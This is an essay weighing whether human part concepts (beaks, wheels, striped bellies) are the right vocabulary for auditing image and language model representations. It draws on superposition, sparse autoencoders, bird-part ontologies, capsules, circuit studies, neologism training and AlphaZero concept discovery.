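# Are human part-whole concepts the right vocabulary for auditing learned representations?

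## Auditing learned representations, and what counts as a part

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal settings until the outputs are right often enough. Engineers choose this procedure but not the computations the network ends up performing. The list of numbers that a photograph produces in a layer is the network's learned representation of that photograph.

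Interpretability researchers try to work out what these patterns mean. When they describe patterns in image models, they very often use the names of parts, such as wheel, beak, paw or striped belly.

An audit is meant to find out what a model relies on and whether that is acceptable. For example, an auditor inspecting a classifier that identifies bird species from photographs might pick out one piece of its internal activity, collect the fifty photographs that activate it most strongly, notice many barred and streaky undersides, and label the activity "striped belly". If the label is right and the classifier uses this activity to identify species, that is reassuring, because a birdwatcher would look at the belly too. But the fifty photographs fit other descriptions as well. The activity might track stripes anywhere on the bird, the upright posture that makes a belly visible, or the reeds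 that striped marsh birds stand among. If it tracks the reeds, the classifier may fail on a photograph of the bird on a lawn, and the label will have led the auditor to miss the problem.

### Features, and why single units disappoint

Researchers use the word "feature" both for something in the picture, such as a floppy ear, and for whatever inside the network responds to it. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of mind and brain, separates the two with a distinction from that field. The property in the world is the content of a representation, and the thing inside the network that carries it is the vehicle. For an audit, it is clearest to use "feature" only for the vehicle. A feature is a unit, direction or region of a network's activity that responds to some property of the input, and a label such as "striped belly" is someone's proposal about its content.

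A unit is a single number in a layer's list. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of many units, which can rise and fall with a property even when no single unit does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds two more candidates, the dictionary items of a sparse autoencoder (explained below) and the nodes of small subnetworks, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. A part could also be a region in the space of possible activity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that some of what a network represents lies along curved surfaces in this space, and that a dictionary of separate directions covers these surfaces only in fragments.

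In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature more strictly, as something whose activity both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to that concept's expression. This is a problem for auditors because it makes causal relevance part of the definition, when the audit is supposed to test for it. A direction could respond to striped bellies even though nothing later in the network depends on it.

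Early researchers hoped that each unit would stand for one thing, but many units respond to several different things and are called polysemantic. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives an example from Olah and colleagues of a unit in an image classifier that responds to the eyes and whiskers of cats, to furry legs and to the shiny fronts of cars.

Part of the explanation is crowding. A layer of a thousand units has room for at most a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a network can represent more properties than that only by letting some directions overlap. This arrangement goes by the name of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two properties share a single number. Dressed up as birds: let f₁ be 1 when the belly is striped and 0 otherwise, let f₂ do the same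 for a red crown, and let the network store only

h = f₁ − f₂

Reading positive values of h as stripes and negative values as a red crown is correct except when a bird has both, because then h = 0 and the reading detects neither. If each property occurs independently with probability p, this reading recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance in each, or about 95% when p is 0.05. Rare properties can therefore share a single number with little loss of accuracy, but that number then represents two unrelated things.

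As Shi and colleagues point out, a unit may also be polysemantic only because of the axes chosen to examine the layer. Suppose stripes drive one unit and red crowns drive another. Rotating the two directions by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both properties, although the directions are still at right angles and the layer holds the same information.

### Two instruments

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activity to test whether they can read a labelled property from it. Write x for the list of n numbers that a photograph produces in some layer. The probe computes

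p = s(w · x + c)

where w is a list of n weights, c is a constant, and s squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that p serves as the estimated probability of a striped belly. The researcher fits w and c on photographs that people have already marked as striped-bellied or not, leaves the network itself untouched, and checks the probe on fresh photographs. The human label comes first. A probe for striped bellies can succeed or fail, but it cannot turn up a property that nobody thought to label.

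A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a small second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activity as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. An ordinary autoencoder forces its input through a narrow middle layer. In a sparse one, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains for language models, the middle layer is much wider than the layers under study; the constraint is that very little of it may be active at once. The encoder and decoder are

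z = σ(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Here z is a list of m numbers, one for each item, or latent, in the dictionary. The matrix E computes how strongly each latent applies to the activity x, b is an offset shared by the encoder and decoder, and σ sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then approximates x as x̂ by adding up the columns of D, one direction per latent, each scaled by its latent's activity. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping few latents active, through either a penalty or a hard limit.

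Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained SAEs of this kind on representations of bird photographs. Their dictionaries held between 128 and 4,096 latents, and most versions allowed 32 to be active at a time, to match the average number of attributes recorded per bird. The researchers chose these numbers, which are not facts about the network. Someone then has to inspect and name each latent, and the names may not fit. Klotz and colleagues also use the running example of "striped belly", which an SAE may split into one latent for stripes and another for the belly region, neither of which matches the label on its own.

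### Four things people call parts

A part-whole concept is a concept of one thing as a component of a larger thing, such as the beak of a bird. Papers on vision use "part" in at least four senses, and a finding about one may not apply to another.

The most familiar kind of part is the named functional component, such as a wheel, a leg or a beak. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) call these semantic parts and describe them as object regions that humans can interpret. A part with a name usually has a function too, such as rolling for a wheel or pecking for a beak.

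A part can also be a geometric segment, a piece of a shape whose boundaries are visible in the outline, such as a bulge between two inward dents. A bird's head often qualifies, but its belly usually does not, because the outline does not mark where the breast ends and the belly begins.

A part can also be a recurring image patch, a small region that appears in many pictures of a class and helps to tell that class from others. Object detectors have long learned "parts" in this sense. Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014) observe in *Detect What You Can* that most such detectors pick whatever best separates the object from its background, and that many are therefore unsuitable for recovering body parts. A patch useful for detection might contain the edge of a wing and some sky.

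"Striped belly" is an attribute bound to a part, rather than any of these. It specifies both a pattern and its location. A stripe feature and a belly feature that are both active do not establish that the belly is striped, since a bird with a striped back and a plain belly would activate both.

### How annotators fix the list

To compare features with parts at scale, researchers need images in which people have marked the parts, and those people need a list to work from. A part ontology is a fixed list of parts and the wholes they belong to, used to label images or features.

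Chen and colleagues built the PASCAL-Part ontology by tracing the parts of objects in an existing collection of photographs with twenty kinds of object. A bicycle is divided into front and back wheels, a chain wheel, handlebar, saddle and headlight. Cats have paws, horses have hooves, and birds have feet. Boats, chairs, dining tables and sofas have only an outline because they lack a consistent set of parts, though most people could point to the legs of a chair. Later users trimmed the list to suit their purposes. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues merged the differently placed wheels of a car into "car wheel" and the upper and lower arm into "arm", and dropped parts that were tiny, such as eyebrows, or had fewer than ten examples. This left 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. Decisions like these determine the denominator when a study reports what fraction of human parts a network has learned.

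The standard ontology for birds comes from CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues report that they took its 312 yes-or-no attributes, in 28 groups, from a website that helps people identify birds. Most concern the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part; belly colour, for instance, has fifteen choices. For each of fifteen parts, five paid online workers clicked on a location, and the median of the clicks became the official position. Wah and colleagues warn that such annotations carry more error and subjectivity than species labels do. *Aligned to the Object, not to the Image* (2018) notes, for example, that it is hard to decide which point represents a wing, and that the five annotators had difficulty agreeing.

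The two ontologies divide a bird differently. PASCAL-Part gives it thirteen parts, including a head, a neck and a torso. CUB's fifteen parts, listed in *Fine-grained pose prediction, normalization, and recognition* (2015), include none of those three, but do include crown, forehead, nape, throat, breast, back and belly. Only eight names appear on both lists. PASCAL-Part has no "belly", so an auditor who checked the running example's feature against it could get no closer than "torso". CUB's own list also changes between papers. *PEEB* (2024) merges left and right to get twelve parts, and *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) regroups the parts into five body regions, with 112 attributes for the head and 15 for the legs.

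CUB's attributes come from a tool that people use to tell species apart, which is also the classifier's task, so there is some reason to expect them to overlap with the categories a network learns. But the tool was made for human eyes and memory, which a network doesn't have, so the overlap may be incomplete. An ontology mismatch is a difference between the categories a model uses and those people use. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, offer a way to make this exact by treating a concept as a set of inputs. For a striped belly, the mismatch is the extent to which the set of photographs that fit people's concept differs from the set that activates a feature. A network's category may be wider or narrower than the human one, or overlap with it only partly. It may also have no name, since Barez and colleagues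 define a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not a human description exists for it.

### Readable, distinct, relied on

Suppose the auditor reports that the classifier "has" a striped-belly concept. That could mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

It could mean that the property is readable, so that a probe can predict from the activity whether the belly is striped. This is a modest claim, because a probe can do well even if the activity encodes only the species, since some species have striped bellies and others do not. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. In the two-property example above, the best linear probe recovers only half the variance, however rare the properties are, but a slightly more complicated probe recovers nearly all of it.

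It could mean that the network has a distinct feature for the property, one that is active only for striped bellies, for example. Klotz and colleagues found that single latents, and even small groups of them, matched CUB's attributes much less well than probes on the same representations did, so much of what the probes could read had no latent of its own. They also tested matched latents by editing photographs to change only one attribute, such as turning a solid belly into a striped one, and checking whether the latents switched on or off as they should. This guards against latents that correlate with the attribute only because of a shared background, but it tests what a latent responds to, not what the classifier does with that latent.

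It could also mean that the output depends on the property. To find out, the auditor has to intervene, either by repainting the belly in the photograph or by switching off the feature inside the network, and see whether the species name changes. The two interventions can give different results, because repainting may change the answer by a route that bypasses the labelled feature.

Shi and colleagues, who grade claims about features on a finer scale of six levels, caution against assuming that each of these answers implies the one before it. Recovering a feature's direction does not establish how the network uses it, and a later layer may use a feature whose value no one can read back accurately.

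People weigh these questions differently and so take three positions on the vocabulary of parts. Some hold that human parts are the right terms for an audit, because people have to be able to check its findings and act on them. Others hold that part names mislead, because a familiar label can make a feature seem understood when the network's categories differ from human ones. Still others would treat a part name such as "striped belly" as a useful but incomplete hypothesis, test it by intervention, and revise or supplement it where it fails.

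## The case for auditing in terms of human parts

Someone who thinks auditors should describe networks in terms of wheels and beaks can argue like this:

1. Objects have parts, and people divide objects into them in much the same way.
2. The same parts recur in many objects and from many viewpoints, so a learner with limited capacity gains by representing each part once and reusing it.
3. Researchers who have looked inside trained image networks have found features for parts, and later features that combine them into wholes.
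4. An audit has to end in claims that people can check, and people can point to a part and alter it.

Therefore, auditors should describe what a network has learned in terms of human parts.

Premises 1 to 3 are reasons to expect networks to divide pictures as people do. Premise 4 is about what makes an audit useful, and it could be true even if networks divided pictures completely differently. Auditors would then make claims that everyone could check but that described the network badly, so premise 4 alone can't establish the conclusion.

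### Where people divide objects

If you push two solid shapes into each other at random, their surfaces almost always meet in a concave crease, like the one around the base of a candle in a birthday cake. A concave crease is therefore a good sign that one piece ends and another begins. For this reason, *Parts of recognition* (Hoffman and Richards, 1984) proposes that human vision divides objects at such creases.

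Many objects have no sharp creases, so Hoffman and Richards generalised the rule. On an outline, curvature is positive where the shape bulges outward and negative where it dents inward. Their minima rule places part boundaries at the points where curvature is more negative than at neighbouring points. Their best-known illustration is the drawing that looks like either a goblet or two faces in profile. If you see faces, the rule divides the contour into forehead, nose, upper lip, lower lip and chin. If you see the goblet, every dent becomes a bulge, so the boundaries move and the contour divides into a base, pieces of stem, a bowl and a lip. They remark that it is "probably no accident" that such parts often have easy names.

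The minima rule can be applied without knowing what the object is. Other theories assume that vision uses a fixed set of part shapes, such as the simple solids called geons, but the minima rule applies to any shape with a reasonably well-behaved surface. This supports premise 1, because people who know different objects and speak different languages should still find the same boundaries.

The rule doesn't settle everything. As Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman point out, it marks points on an outline without determining which points to join, so they added a preference for the shortest cuts. What counts as a part also depends on scale. A nose is a part of a face, and at a finer scale a wart is a part of the nose. Boundaries also don't determine what a part is called. In the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck, the boundaries stay the same while the rabbit's ears become the duck's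 bill. The rule also doesn't help with a bird's belly.

In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Tversky and Hemenway (1984) reanalysed lists from an earlier experiment, in which people had 90 seconds to write down the attributes of a category. The categories were general (furniture), everyday (chair) or specific (kitchen chair). Judges then corrected the lists, for example by adding true attributes that people had left out. Parts made up 20% of the attributes for general categories, 64% for everyday ones and 60% for specific ones. For plants and animals, the corrected figures were closer together (40%, 52% and 38%), but there was a sharp peak at everyday categories in the uncorrected lists (25%, 70% and 46%).

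Tversky and Hemenway's explanation is that people mention what sets a thing apart from its alternatives. A trunk distinguishes a tree from grass but not a pine from an oak. Everyday categories differ mostly in their parts, while the specific categories within them mostly share parts and differ in other ways.

How much people agree about parts depends on the object. Tversky and Hemenway asked fifteen students to rate how good a part each item on a list was, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from 0.21 for trucks to 0.66 for saws and lettuces, with cars at 0.25. They call this good agreement, which seems generous for the vehicles. But the lists contained mostly decent parts, which lowers the correlations, and people can agree that a car has wheels while disagreeing about how to rank forty-eight candidates.

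Murphy points out that birds and cats both have "legs", but a bird with a cat's legs would look very strange, and there is no obvious test of whether people think of the two as one kind of part. When an auditor labels a feature "leg", it is therefore unclear whether the label refers to one kind of part or several.

The bird classifier from the previous section is a hard case for premise 1, because species are specific categories. Among the ten familiar birds in Tversky and Hemenway's study, the median part belonged to all ten, while the median non-part attribute belonged to two. Learning that a network detects beaks therefore reveals little about how it distinguishes a robin from a sparrow. A defender of parts can reply that people add modifiers to parts when they describe specific kinds. About a third of the parts people listed for specific plants and animals had a modifier, as in "white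 petals", compared with a tenth for everyday categories. "Striped belly" is also a modified part, in which the stripes distinguish the species and the belly is where to look for them.

### Why a learner might reuse parts

Hoffman and Richards also give two reasons for a visual system to use parts. First, objects often hide one another, and a memory organised by parts can still recognise an object from the parts that remain visible. Second, many objects bend. If each of the five fingers of a hand can take three positions, a system that stores whole hands needs 3⁵ = 243 templates, while one that stores fingers needs 15 descriptions, plus one for the palm and a way to represent how the parts fit together.

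Parts also help with changes of viewpoint. Let the matrix P give the position, size and orientation of a nose relative to the camera, and let R be the fixed spatial relation between the nose and its face. The pose of the face is then PR. Moving the camera multiplies both poses by some matrix M, and

(MP)R = M(PR)

so the same R works from every viewpoint. As *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) describes it, the poses of the parts change with the view while the part-whole relations stay fixed. A network that learned R once would not need to learn the face again from each angle.

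Geoffrey Hinton has spent years trying to build networks that represent parts and wholes. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) argues that people analyse scenes into hierarchies of parts and wholes and represent the fixed spatial relations between them. To understand images as people do, networks need some way to represent these hierarchies. This is difficult because every image has a different hierarchy, while the network's units and connections stay the same.

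Capsules were the first attempt at a solution. In Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, a capsule is a group of units dedicated to one type of part or object. Its activity is a vector u. The length of u represents the probability that the thing is present, and its direction represents properties such as pose. For each whole that it might belong to, a part capsule makes a prediction:

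û = Wu

where W is a matrix that the network has learned for that pair of part and whole. If the nose capsule and the mouth capsule predict the same face, in the same pose, then the face capsule becomes active. Over a few rounds, the network strengthens the connections from parts whose predictions agree with the result and weakens the others. Many ordinary networks instead use max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. *Learning with Capsules* (2022) describes the difference: pooling can establish that the parts are present somewhere, while capsules also require their poses to fit together.

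Capsules had some success on small datasets but have not scaled well to larger ones. Hinton attributes this to the fact that they force the designer to decide whether, for example, a car headlight and an eye are the same type of part. If one capsule represents both, its activity can't predict whether the whole is a car or a face. If two capsules represent them, the network can't exploit the similarity in how they relate to their wholes.

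Hinton's proposed remedy, GLOM, drops fixed part types. Every small patch of the image gets a stack of perhaps five vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy. A patch at the edge of a nostril might end up with vectors for a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. The network repeatedly updates each vector by averaging its previous value, predictions from the levels above and below, and similar vectors at nearby patches. Patches that belong to the same thing should settle on the same vector and form what Hinton calls an island. Small islands at one level lie inside larger islands at the next, so the island for a nose lies inside the island for a face.

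GLOM would spare an auditor the search for part features, because its islands would show which patches the network had grouped together. Hinton expected a working GLOM to make such networks much easier to interpret, but his paper opens with the words "This paper does not describe a working system." Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, built a system on its principles and tested it on small images. Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, still describe an implementation of GLOM as elusive.

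All of this supports premise 2, that some reusable pieces are useful, but it doesn't follow that those pieces are the parts humans name. A learner might do well with a single piece that covers both the headlight and the eye, which no human list of parts contains. GLOM's islands wouldn't come with names either, so someone would still have to decide whether a given island was what people call a beak.

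Defenders first reply that concave creases are properties of objects, which a camera records as well as an eye does. Objects also tend to bend at these creases, so a learner can use fewer templates for hands by dividing them where people do. The defenders' second reply is that a classifier learns whatever helps it produce the labels people chose. If everyday categories differ mainly in their parts, learning about legs and shades helps a network tell chairs from lamps. I think the first reply doesn't adequately explain the names of parts, nor the second the distinctions between species.

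A crease in an object determines where a part ends, but not what counts as the same part in other objects. A network that has to tell two sparrows apart also gains nothing from detecting that both have wings.

### The car detector

Capsules and GLOM have a part-whole hierarchy built in. Premise 3 is about ordinary networks, which are not designed with one. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, matched single units to human labels and found some that respond to parts, even though the networks had not been trained to detect parts. The best-known example of such features combining into a whole comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*. The example is now dated, since the network they studied, InceptionV1, is an image classifier from 2014.

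InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The weights connecting an earlier feature to a later one therefore form a small map. The earlier feature excites the later one when it is active where the map's weights are positive, and inhibits it when it is active where they are negative.

In a layer past the middle of the network, Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cars. Its inputs include features for wheels, windows and car bodies. Leaving out its many other inputs, its activity is

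car = max(0, b + Σ [a(u)·wheel(u) + c(u)·window(u) + d(u)·body(u)])

where u runs over the positions in the grid, b is a constant, and a, c and d are the three maps of weights. The map for wheels favours the bottom of the grid and the map for windows favours the top. So the unit responds to more than a collection of car parts: wheels above windows should excite it less than windows above wheels.

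This reading depends on having the right labels for the features. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah's talk about the same work, gives the example of a unit that seems to detect dog heads. It might instead detect snouts, or a fur texture that occurs only on heads. To find out, the researchers adjusted an image step by step to make the unit as active as possible. The result contained eyes, a snout and fur in a head-like arrangement, which favours "dog head" over the alternatives.

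The next layer fits premise 3 less well. It has no dedicated car unit, and the network instead spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues regard this as superposition, which does little harm here because cars and dogs seldom appear together. An auditor who had found a clear assembly of parts in the earlier layer would find dog detectors that also respond to cars in this one.

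The examples may also be unrepresentative. Olah estimated in the talk that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well. Their coverage was best in the early layers, at around 80%, but those layers mostly contain features for things like edges and curves rather than parts. Olah and colleagues call their evidence that the same features form in different networks anecdotal, and it concerns low-level features, not parts such as wheels. Olah adds that some networks trained to play Atari games seem largely not to learn features with recognisable meanings. Modi and Rawat report that an earlier system of theirs wrongly assumed that the layers of a transformer, a more recent kind of network, naturally encode part-whole hierarchies. They mention this only in passing, without details, so it is weak evidence, but it is still a reason to be cautious about generalising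 from InceptionV1.

Defenders can answer that a chosen example still counts, and that claims about circuits can be refuted, because people who understand a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. Olah's talk describes such a test on InceptionV1, which has separate features for heads that face left and heads that face right. When the researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is evidence that the network relied on the detector, which a label alone never provides. It refutes the view that networks use only textures or other patterns without names. It doesn't establish how much of a network works this way, even with 3,000 of 10,000 units well understood.

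### Claims that people can check

Suppose an auditor reports that a classifier recognises cars by their wheels. Anyone can check whether the photographs that activate the "wheel" feature contain wheels, and anyone with an image editor can paint the wheels out and see whether the classifier's answer changes. People can also judge whether the reliance is acceptable, since they know what wheels have to do with cars. If the auditor instead reported that the classifier relies on a particular weighted sum of 512 units, a researcher could test the claim by switching that direction off, but nobody could tell from the weights whether to be worried.

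Tversky and Hemenway noticed that a part name like "handle" refers both to an appearance (long, thin, the right size for a hand) and to a function (grasping). Words such as "red" and "heavy" don't refer to both. This makes part names especially good for auditing, because they give an inspector something to find in the picture and, often, a reason why it should matter.

But people can point to and alter many things that aren't parts. They can crop out the reeds behind a marsh bird or change the colour of its plumage. They can also check features they had no word for. Olah and colleagues found units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry areas on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. They named these units high-low frequency detectors and note that they could test them with the same methods they used for curves, including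 artificial images. Premise 4 therefore supports describing features in terms that people can check, which include parts but are not limited to them.

Defenders can accept that networks learn features that aren't human parts and still argue that parts are the sensible place to start, because people already know them. Someone has to explain a high-low frequency detector before anyone else can look for one. A shared list of parts also lets different auditors compare their results. The drawback is that a fixed list can hide features that people would understand. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own method gives a low interpretability score to a unit that matches a human concept missing from their collection of labels.

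## The case that human part concepts distort what a model represents

A list of parts can leave out features that people would understand once someone pointed them out. Part names may also mislead even where they seem to fit, which is a more serious worry. An auditor who labels a feature "beak" will tend to assume the feature covers whatever people mean by a beak, and may stop looking for cases where it doesn't.

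Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that human words in general have this problem. They work on language models and hardly mention parts, so it is unclear how much of their argument applies to parts such as beaks and wheels.

### Two overlapping sets

Hewitt and colleagues assume, rather than try to prove, that people and machines divide up the world differently. Some concepts may be common to both, while others may belong only to people or only to a machine. Their example of a concept that only a machine has comes from the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised expert players, and AlphaGo won. The move may have reflected a general pattern in the position that nobody has yet identified.

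More boldly, they expect that a close enough look at any concept people and machines seem to share would show that the two versions differ. This claim matters most for an audit, because auditors use a part name precisely when a feature seems to match it.

Confirmation bias makes such differences easy to miss. Researchers want to find human-like concepts in networks, and they can more easily believe they have found one when it has a familiar name. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues accept "sentiment" as a first guess but prefer to call the unit's concept sentiment_M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

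More generally, they propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. A useful new word is neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. New words can also combine with old ones. For example, if good_M meant what a model treats as a good answer, and the model's judgement matched people's except that it preferred answers that were too long, a user could ask for a short good_M answer.

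### Teaching a language model a new word

A language model looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a table that gives it a list of numbers called an embedding. Everything the model computes about a text starts from these lists. Hewitt and colleagues add one row to the table, for a new word w, and train only that row. If e is the new embedding and θ stands for all the model's existing weights, training looks for

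the e that minimises the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻), with θ fixed

Here x is a prompt containing w, y⁺ is an answer that fits the intended meaning, and y⁻ is one that doesn't. The loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to produce y⁺ rather than y⁻. It also includes a term that rewards making y⁺ more likely than it was originally, because in early runs both answers became less likely and the model's text became incoherent. Since θ never changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the prompt doesn't contain w.

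They tried this on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. In the first experiment, they replaced "ensure" with a new word in instructions such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Gemma never met the length limits on the test questions with the ordinary word, but often did with the new one. For example, its tiramisu recipe was 344 words too short with "ensure" and the right length with the new word, although the steps in the longer recipe never use the ladyfingers.

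The second experiment tested the variety of Gemma's answers. When asked to pick a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always picks 5 or 7. If one of the nine numbers is correct, random guessing would find it within 40 tries more than 99% of the time, but Gemma's chance after 100 tries was only about 20%. A new word, trained on successive different answers from a stronger model, greatly increased the variety of Gemma's guesses and so its chance of success.

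In both experiments, the researchers taught the model a human concept that they could already state. In the third, they trained a new word, good_M, to stand for the model's own concept of a good answer. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 questions and rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-rated answers. When asked for "extremely good_M" answers, Gemma wrote effusively and rated the results 3.8 on average. When asked for "extremely not good_M" answers, a request that did not appear in training, it tended to refuse, and the average rating was 3.2.

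This is the only one of the three experiments that tries to learn something from the model, and it is weak evidence that people need new words. The ratings came from asking Gemma, in ordinary English, how good each answer was, so good_M records how the model applies an existing word. The main finding, that Gemma rates effusive answers highly and refusals poorly, can also be stated in ordinary English.

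### Asking the model what the word means

Later the same year, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of experiments in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained a newer Gemma model on words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, refusal and single-sentence answers. On average, each word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. Six of the seven closed at least 95%, while the word for long answers closed only 36%.

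They then asked the model to describe its new words, and tested each description by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. The longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, so they were often useful. But a description can be useful without being accurate. One of Gemma's descriptions of the word for incorrect answers mentioned truncated sentences and "a digital shrug", but not falsehood. A long description of that word closed 127% of the gap.

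When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" is an ordinary English word, but these models respond to it in a way that no English speaker would expect. This effect was measured rather than assumed, and it supports the claim that concepts which look shared may differ.

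### Chess ideas without names

The best evidence for concepts that people don't have comes from chess. The program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

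They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can learn and then use. Their example happens to be a part: a person who has grasped the concept of a beak can pick out the beaks of birds. Inside AlphaZero, they treat a concept as a direction v in a layer's activity. To find one, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with a worse line that it considered, and solve

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

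where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the layer's activity t moves into the better and the worse line. The solution is a direction, built from few units, that is at least as active throughout the better plan. For plans whose purpose is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Most of these directions were of no use, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they checked whether they could reconstruct each direction better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

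The four grandmasters had all won world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
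|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Combined performance rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). It improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero puts it on that square too, but first attacks with it from further up the board, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn. The advance weakens Black's king just enough that White can later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but people were surprised to see the two combined in a position where the usual principles advise against it.

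As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the grandmasters may have improved partly because the examples primed them to look for strange moves in general. A control group that studied equally strange but unrelated puzzles would have helped settle this. The researchers made a similar comparison with earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned much less from randomly chosen positions than from positions illustrating a concept. That makes it more plausible that the directions carry specific, learnable content, but it doesn't establish what the four grandmasters learned from a dozen or so puzzles each.

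The study is relevant to vocabulary because the researchers taught the concepts by example rather than by name. They found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them. Their best label for one was roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not help anyone find the right move.

### Do networks need human concepts at all?

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) argues that a network's ability to recognise sweaters does not show that it has the concepts people use to recognise them, such as sleeves. The network could correctly tell sweaters from shoes by their shape, by pleats and laces, by a knitted texture that people don't use, or by some accident of how the photographs were taken.

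The evidence suggests to Freiesleben that networks use a mixture of concepts that people use and concepts that they don't. Engineers routinely reuse a network trained on one task for another, which wouldn't work if it had learned only accidents of the first dataset. There is also direct evidence that networks use some human concepts. For example, a classifier uses the colour red to recognise fire engines. But networks can also be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. A little noise, invisible to people, can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, so the network must be sensitive to something that people are not. Work by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that such patterns are often reliable clues in ordinary photographs. Freiesleben guesses that the useful concepts people don't use outnumber those they do.

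Freiesleben is even more sceptical that single units stand for human concepts. A piece of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies and removing it takes away what the concept contributes to the output. Network Dissection, the method that Zhou, Bau and colleagues used to match units to labels, tests only the first condition, and the matches are loose. The method takes the area where a unit's active region overlaps the labelled region and divides it by the total area the two cover. A score of 0.04 counted as a match, and even the best examples reached only about 0.3. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". When researchers later removed units, the network's accuracy on the affected class fell by only about 8% on average, although in one case it fell by half.

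These numbers are evidence against labelling units one at a time, but not against the idea that a network represents wings or wheels across many units. Freiesleben would accept that a network represents human concepts if someone showed that its units satisfied both conditions.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that networks may have "functional concept proxies" instead of concepts. A proxy plays the same role as a human concept in some tasks but not in others. A person connects the concept of a dog to legs, fur and ears, and can use those connections to solve new problems. A network may classify dogs correctly without having learned the connections, and it will then fail at tasks that depend on them.

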